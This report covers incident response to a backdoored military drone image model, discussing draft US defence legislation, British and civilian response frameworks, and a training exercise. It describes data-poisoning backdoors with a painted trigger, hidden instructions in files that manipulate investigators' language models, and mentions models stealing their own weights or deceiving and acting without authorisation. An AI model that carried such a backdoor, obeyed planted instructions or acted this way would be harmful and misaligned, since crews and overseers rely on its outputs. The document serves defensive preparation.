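Draft section 1513 matters more for a repaired model. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that materially influence decisions about force, including those used for planning and target selection. Lawmakers worried that AI might generate target lists or operational plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The new policy would need criteria and procedures for quickly fielding a system after "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". It would also need safeguards and notifications for systems with conditional or temporary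 approval, and testing that matches the risk of the mission.

Retraining a drone model without poisoned images would presumably count as a material change, at least if the model's labels help select targets. The draft leaves the Pentagon to define "material change" and to decide how many tests are enough. The Pentagon could require a staged return like the one described above, or allow a shortcut that skips most of it.

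The provisions had not become law by late November 2026. Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists them as sections 1523 and 1524 of the version that the committee sent to the full House in June. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate's armed services committee had proposed much more detailed rules on autonomous weapons, so the final bill might not keep the House wording.

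Congress was still negotiating the final text of the defense bill on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). The elections that month added to the uncertainty, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) called the bill's future "uncertain and politically complicated". If the two chambers don't agree before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and the next Congress has to start again.

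### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. JSP 936 covers a system from planning to retirement and treats testing and assurance as continuing work. A British team that retrains a model therefore can't rely only on the previous version's test results. It has to consider what the change affects and show that the system is still dependable for its intended use, with closer scrutiny where the risks are higher.

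This is closer to draft section 1513 than to the 30-day target, because the amount of evidence required depends on the risk and not on a release date. JSP 936 also has no equivalent of that target. A British drone unit would still have to set its own pass marks, including how many pictures of orange squares the new model must get right.

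## Reporting the attack and rehearsing the response

The drone unit should report a suspected attack long before it has a repaired model, because other units may be flying drones that use the same model weights. The people who can help work for several organisations, and some of them will first hear of the unit when it calls about the attack. They need to agree in advance who does what.

### The first hour, day and week

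| Role | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Stop acting on unconfirmed labels, save the image, report it | Fly with the fallback and report its errors | Tell investigators what they saw |
| Commander | Chooses a restriction and names someone to run the response | Reviews the restriction, decides what to tell other units | Decides when to load a replacement |
| Cyber defenders | Copy the weights and logs, compare hashes | Look for an intruder, revoke stolen passwords | Close the break-in and clear the update channel |
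| Model developers | Run the stored test cases | Sort the errors, test any suspected trigger | Search the training data and start retraining |
| Supplier | Answers the call and stops sending updates | Hands over server logs, lists other customers with the same model | Pays for and delivers the replacement |
| Intelligence staff | Judge whether the errors help the enemy | Advise on how much to reveal | Watch whether the enemy changes its methods |
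| Allies | Ignore the suspect labels on any shared map | Check whether they have the same model or data | Send back their own findings |

In this example the developers work for the supplier. The table lists the two separately because the supplier's managers control things that the developers don't, such as the server logs and the customer list.

Whoever runs the response should keep a written timeline and note on the first day any differences between the clocks on the drones, the contractor's server and the shared map. The clocks may be several minutes apart or use different time zones, and investigators who don't account for this might wrongly conclude that the mislabeling began before the intruder arrived.

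### Following a civilian playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework lists who does each task and who is accountable for it. For example, an engineer takes a model offline and the incident commander is accountable, which would suit the drone unit. Lawyers are accountable for external communications, but a military unit would probably make the commander accountable instead, because a careless message could help the enemy.

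The framework includes sample playbooks in a format that software can run step by step. The one for poisoned training data is short:

1. A program scans the data for odd labels and for changes in the mix of examples. The sample sets the threshold for an anomaly at 0.85.
2. A person reviews the scores and judges whether poisoning is likely.
3. The playbook ends.

The drone unit's contractor could follow this almost as written. It would have to replace the scan, because the sample points to a table of data and the drone model learns from images. It would also have to set a new threshold using images it knows to be clean.

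But the playbook ends the same way whether or not the reviewer finds poisoning. Under the coalition's own template, every playbook should cover severity, containment, recovery and communication, but the steps in this one cover none of them. The playbook for prompt injection goes further, with actions that depend on where the hidden instruction came from, followed by steps to alert security staff and record the incident.

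The contractor can fill the gap because the format lets one playbook start another. If the reviewer thinks poisoning is likely, the next steps could be to call the unit's commander, copy the data and weights, and trace the bad images. For recovery, the framework sensibly recommends removing the poisoned data, returning to a secure version and trying to reproduce the attack before restoring service.

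The coalition wrote its response plan for language models and the systems built around them, so it offers a drone unit little guidance on cameras, painted vehicles or aircraft that don't return. The unit also can't run the scan itself, because the contractor holds the data. If intruders are still on the contractor's server, they may be able to read the results.

The scan would probably miss the launchers under lorry-shaped covers too, because the labels match the pictures. The unit would need evidence from the ground, such as a captured cover.

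The framework also advises making forensic copies before containment. A crew about to act on a false "ambulance" label can't wait for the copies, but it can stop using the labels immediately without destroying evidence, as long as nobody reloads the model until the cyber defenders have copied it.

### The evidence to keep

For an image model, the unit should keep the weights, the list that turns numbers into labels, the settings, the suspect images with their labels, and the record of who loaded each version. For a language model, the unit needs to keep the raw answers because they vary between runs. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends keeping the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the user's request, and a record of any outside tools the model used.

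For each copied file, someone should record its hash, who copied it and when, and who has held it since. The record matters most if the unit and the contractor later disagree about who let the intruder in.

Storage limits how much the unit can keep. If each image is two megabytes, 10,000 images a day take up 20 gigabytes, or 600 gigabytes over a month. The coalition accepts such limits and advises developers to decide during design what to retain. The unit might keep every label and hash for two years, but only a random sample of the images and those recorded around the time of an alarm. It should keep the record of additions to the training data at least as long, since the enemy may not use a backdoor until months after planting it.

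Investigators may want a language model to help them read the logs, but the coalition warns that attackers can target such tools. An instruction hidden in a captured file could manipulate the investigators' model just as it manipulated the one under investigation, so they should run theirs on an isolated computer and check its important findings by hand.

### Whom to warn, and how much to say

The first report should be short enough to send within the hour. It should give the model's name and hash, the time, what went wrong, what the unit has done and what the recipient should do. It should also separate facts, such as "the model labeled three tanks as ambulances", from guesses, which might include "the contractor had a break-in", so that other headquarters don't repeat a guess as a fact.

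The report should go to the next headquarters, the cyber defenders, the supplier and everyone who uses the labels. The inventory and component records should show which other units have the same model, or another model trained on the same data.

The more people the unit warns, the more likely the enemy is to find out. Secrecy matters a great deal with the orange square because the enemy paints it on the vehicles it most wants to protect. Once the intelligence staff know the trigger, they can search the video for orange squares and find those vehicles. If the enemy learns that its trigger is known, it will wash off the paint and perhaps switch to one that nobody has found.

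A rough calculation can help. Suppose *n* other units use the model, a warning would save each of them *L* points a day, keeping the discovery secret is worth *V* points a day, and *q* is the chance that the warning leaks. Warning them is better when:

*n* × *L* > *q* × *V*

If a warning is worth two points to each of 12 other units and a leak would expose a secret worth 40 points, the expected benefit equals the expected loss at a leak probability of 60%. At a leak probability of 30%, the unit should therefore send the warning. With only two other units, the break-even probability falls to 10%, so at the same 30% risk it would be better to send an officer to tell each commander in person.

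Keeping the discovery of a trigger secret leaves other crews to act on labels that someone knows to be false. The unit that found the trigger gets much of the benefit of secrecy while other units suffer the harm, so a headquarters responsible for all of them should quickly decide whether to send a warning. If it can't decide within a few hours, I expect most commanders would want the warning sent.

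Headquarters can warn units without explaining the attack, by telling them to have an analyst confirm any "ambulance" label from the model version with a certain hash. Only the intelligence staff and the developers need to know about the orange square. The enemy could still realize that the attack has been discovered if crews suddenly start attacking vehicles they had ignored for weeks, so the staff should assume that the secret won't last.

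The supplier needs more detail than most recipients, because its engineers can't find the bad images without examples of the fault. The unit should remove locations and flight times from these examples, then send them by a route that avoids the supplier's compromised server.

Allies may run the same model without having access to the same secrets. A short message with the hash, the dates and the recommended action would be enough to protect them. Getting permission to release the message could take longer than writing it, so the unit's headquarters should agree on a standard form with its allies in peacetime and have the security staff approve the form's fixed wording.

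Civilian defenders share warnings more openly. The coalition recommends reporting vulnerabilities to AI providers, adding to public catalogues of attacks, and using STIX, a standard format for information about threats. The hash of a tampered weights file is easy to include in a STIX report and reveals little about where the unit is fighting. The orange square should stay out of public reports at least until every affected unit has a clean model.

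### The Pentagon reporting programme that Congress has proposed

A central reporting office could spare a unit the work of finding every other user. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would create one for the Department of Defense. An official would receive reports, look for patterns, and issue alerts and guidance. The programme would also need a way to share logs, system data and model information promptly, which could help units whose contracts don't cover access.

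The draft defines a covered AI incident as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades performance or reliability in real use or a realistic test
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

None of these requires an attacker, so a unit could report three tanks labelled as ambulances without first proving the cause. The last item also covers near misses, such as a false label that an analyst corrected in time.

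A separate definition of vulnerabilities covers weaknesses that could materially affect a mission, compromise a system's integrity, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised behaviour. A dormant backdoor would clearly qualify. The ordinary weakness of image models to patterned panels might also qualify, in which case nearly every vehicle-recognition model would have a reportable vulnerability. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the definitions "incredibly broad". Important reports could be missed among too many routine ones, much as real alarms are missed among false ones in a drone unit.

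The official would decide whether each report needs a response locally, from the programme that runs the system, or across the whole department. The draft gives no criteria for choosing. Presumably, one drone with a failing memory card is a local matter, a bad update to one model is a matter for its programme, and poisoned images in a dataset that several services share would need a department-wide response. The draft requires "prompt" reports but sets no deadline.

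Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could all report in good faith through a protected process. The department couldn't punish them "on the basis of that report alone". As Wiley points out, this may protect contractors less than they hope. A contractor that reported a break-in couldn't lose its contract for reporting it, but might still lose it for leaving the server open. Analysts who had mislabelled the launchers would be in a similar position, and some probably wouldn't report it.

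The Secretary of Defense would report on the programme to the congressional defence committees every year from 2027 to 2031, giving the number of reports and any significant trends. The annual report would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. The Pentagon would have to take care with the unclassified part, since an enemy that saw a sudden rise in reports about one kind of system could infer that its attack had worked.

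The House included an AI incident reporting programme in the defence policy bill it passed in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiations over the final text could change or remove the programme. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If he's right, a dispute over spending could delay the programme too.

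### When the fix has to come before further use

For incidents that need a department-wide response, draft section 1501 requires, in addition to reporting, a written plan of corrective action and validation that any mitigation measures in the plan "have been implemented before continued operational use".

The reason for this rule is that each commander sees only part of the harm. If 13 units fly with the same backdoored model, the enemy can use the trigger against all of them at once. Each commander may have good local reasons to keep using the model for another week, but these temporary exceptions can easily last for months.

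During a battle, following the rule could do more harm than the attack. In the earlier example of an enemy assault, the unit lost 15 points a day if it withdrew the model, and 3 + 10*p* points a day if it kept the model and had analysts confirm strike labels, where *p* is the chance that the model is compromised. Over five days, the unit would lose 75 points with withdrawal. With confirmation, it would lose 40 points if *p* were 50%, and 65 even if the model were certainly compromised. A good second model would change this comparison, but a unit without one would be safer breaking the rule.

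How often this happens would depend on which mitigation the plan lists. If it lists retraining, the drones might have to wait weeks for a new model. If it lists confirmation by analysts, the unit could put that in place within hours and carry on. The wording also requires proof only that the measures are in place, not that they work, so a hurried official could meet the requirement with a measure that does nothing about the backdoor.

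The section has no waiver. An official who expects that a department-wide classification would ground drones in combat may choose a lower one, and Congress would then learn less about the most serious incidents. The same draft bars the Pentagon from buying a quantum computer that hasn't passed validation, but lets the Secretary of Defense waive the ban case by case and explain the waiver to Congress within 15 days. A similar waiver for AI systems in combat, with confirmation by analysts as a condition, would remove most of the conflict. Draft section 1513 says that its own policy update needn't interrupt current operations, but that protection doesn't extend to section 1501.

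### What suppliers would have to disclose

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026. The bill would add reporting duties to the Pentagon's contracts with suppliers of "frontier" models, meaning large or general-purpose models that the Secretary designates as important to national security.

| What the supplier discovers | Deadline for the first report |
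|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or credible evidence of an attempt, including by the model itself | 72 hours |
| A foreign adversary's attempt to get into the system or steal its secrets | 72 hours |
| A compromised supplier of software, hardware, cloud services or data | 72 hours |
| Poisoned or altered training data, document stores, stored versions, safety filters or update systems | 72 hours |
| A serious vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days |
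| Concerning behaviour that the supplier hadn't disclosed, such as deception or unauthorised action | 7 days |

The longer deadline for reporting backdoors is odd, because poisoning is one of the main ways to plant them. A supplier that finds a backdoor but doesn't yet know its origin could wait a week to report it, while crews keep using the model.

Each report would have to identify, as far as the supplier knows, the affected model, the likely method, whether anyone altered the weights or data, the possible effect on military operations and what the supplier has done in response. The Secretary would pass it to the contracting officer, the Pentagon's AI, information and acquisition chiefs, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and Cyber Command. The two armed services committees would get a notice within seven days of the first report, so they might hear about a theft ten days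 after the supplier discovered it.

That list doesn't mention the units that use the model. The Secretary could add them, but a unit would do better to require in its own contract that the supplier call it directly within hours. The drone unit would need that clause anyway, because a contractor that makes only a small vehicle-recognition model probably wouldn't count as a frontier supplier.

Other parts of S. 4656 would apply to the drone model if it supports lethal targeting. Before deployment, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system has, as appropriate, fallback procedures in case it is compromised, adequate logs, and clear instructions for operators on how to switch it off. This requirement would fill one of the gaps in the fiscal 2026 act.

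### An exercise for the drone unit

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop exercise every three months, in which people talk through a hypothetical attack. This is an easy way to find problems such as an out-of-date emergency number for the supplier. But a tabletop exercise can't measure detection delay, because the players are told about the attack, so the unit should also hold a live exercise at least once a year.

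For the live version, the unit could fly five drones over a training area for two days. The contractor would prepare a copy of the drone model with the orange-square backdoor, and the exercise staff would load it onto only those five drones. The staff wouldn't tell the crews or analysts how many events to expect.

| Time | What the exercise staff do | Cause | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:00 | Add errors of many kinds on a snowy road | Drift | Link the errors to the weather and keep flying |
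| Day 1, 10:00 | Damage the model file on one drone's memory card | Fault | Ground that drone and check the rest |
| Day 1, 13:00 | Swap "armoured vehicle" and "ambulance" in one drone's label list | Attack | Stop the drone before take-off |
| Day 1, 15:00 | Drive armoured vehicles with orange squares among ordinary traffic | Attack | Compare the false labels and find the square |
| Day 2, 09:00 | Put patterned panels on scrap lorries | Provocation | Remove the panels from the error count and keep the model |
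| Day 2, 11:00 | Announce an assault, cut the radio link and remove the commander | Combat | The deputy takes over, and crews follow the rules set before take-off |
| Day 2, 14:00 | Give the intelligence cell a file with a hidden instruction | Attack | Find the omitted bridge and check other summaries |

If the unit discovers the backdoor on the first afternoon, the staff should let it switch to the fallback and then restore a clean model for the second day. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the panels or the square had caused an alarm.

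The unit should record four measures:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | From the start of each attack to the first alarm |
| False alarms | Alarms without an attack, and any restrictions that followed |
| Time to fallback | From the alarm until each drone has switched |
| Time to a revalidated model | From the alarm until the commander accepts a tested replacement |

A short detection delay means little without the number of false alarms, because a unit could detect every attack within ten minutes just by raising an alarm every ten minutes.

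The average time to fallback can mislead. If four drones switch in five minutes and the fifth is out with a patrol for six hours, the average is 76 minutes, which is far from the actual time for any of them. The unit should report the slowest drone's time separately, since its crew acts on the bad labels the longest.

Producing a revalidated model will take much longer than two days. The contractor can keep timing the exercise after the crews go home, while it retrains the backdoored copy from clean data and runs the unit's tests on the result. It should record the time for each step, because faster computers won't help much if most of the delay comes from checking images or waiting for a signature.

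If the unit detects all three attacks in one exercise, the 95% upper limit on its chance of missing such an attack is still about 63%, because the sample is small. After four exercises with 12 attacks in total and no misses, the limit falls to about 22%, provided the staff keep changing the attacks so that the crews don't just learn to look for orange squares.

The exercise also creates a danger, because it puts a deliberately compromised model near working drones. The staff should set every operational drone to reject that model's hash, and should delete all copies of the model when the contractor finishes with them. Everyone also needs a code word that means "this is not part of the exercise", in case a real attack begins during it.

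The coalition suggests reviewing an incident within one or two weeks of resolving it and focusing on weaknesses in the system instead of blame. A combat unit should take notes the same evening, because some of the people involved may be elsewhere in two weeks. Each problem needs an owner and a deadline, and the next exercise should repeat the situation in which it arose. For example, if the deputy commander didn't know that she could withdraw the model, the staff should take the commander out of the next exercise too.
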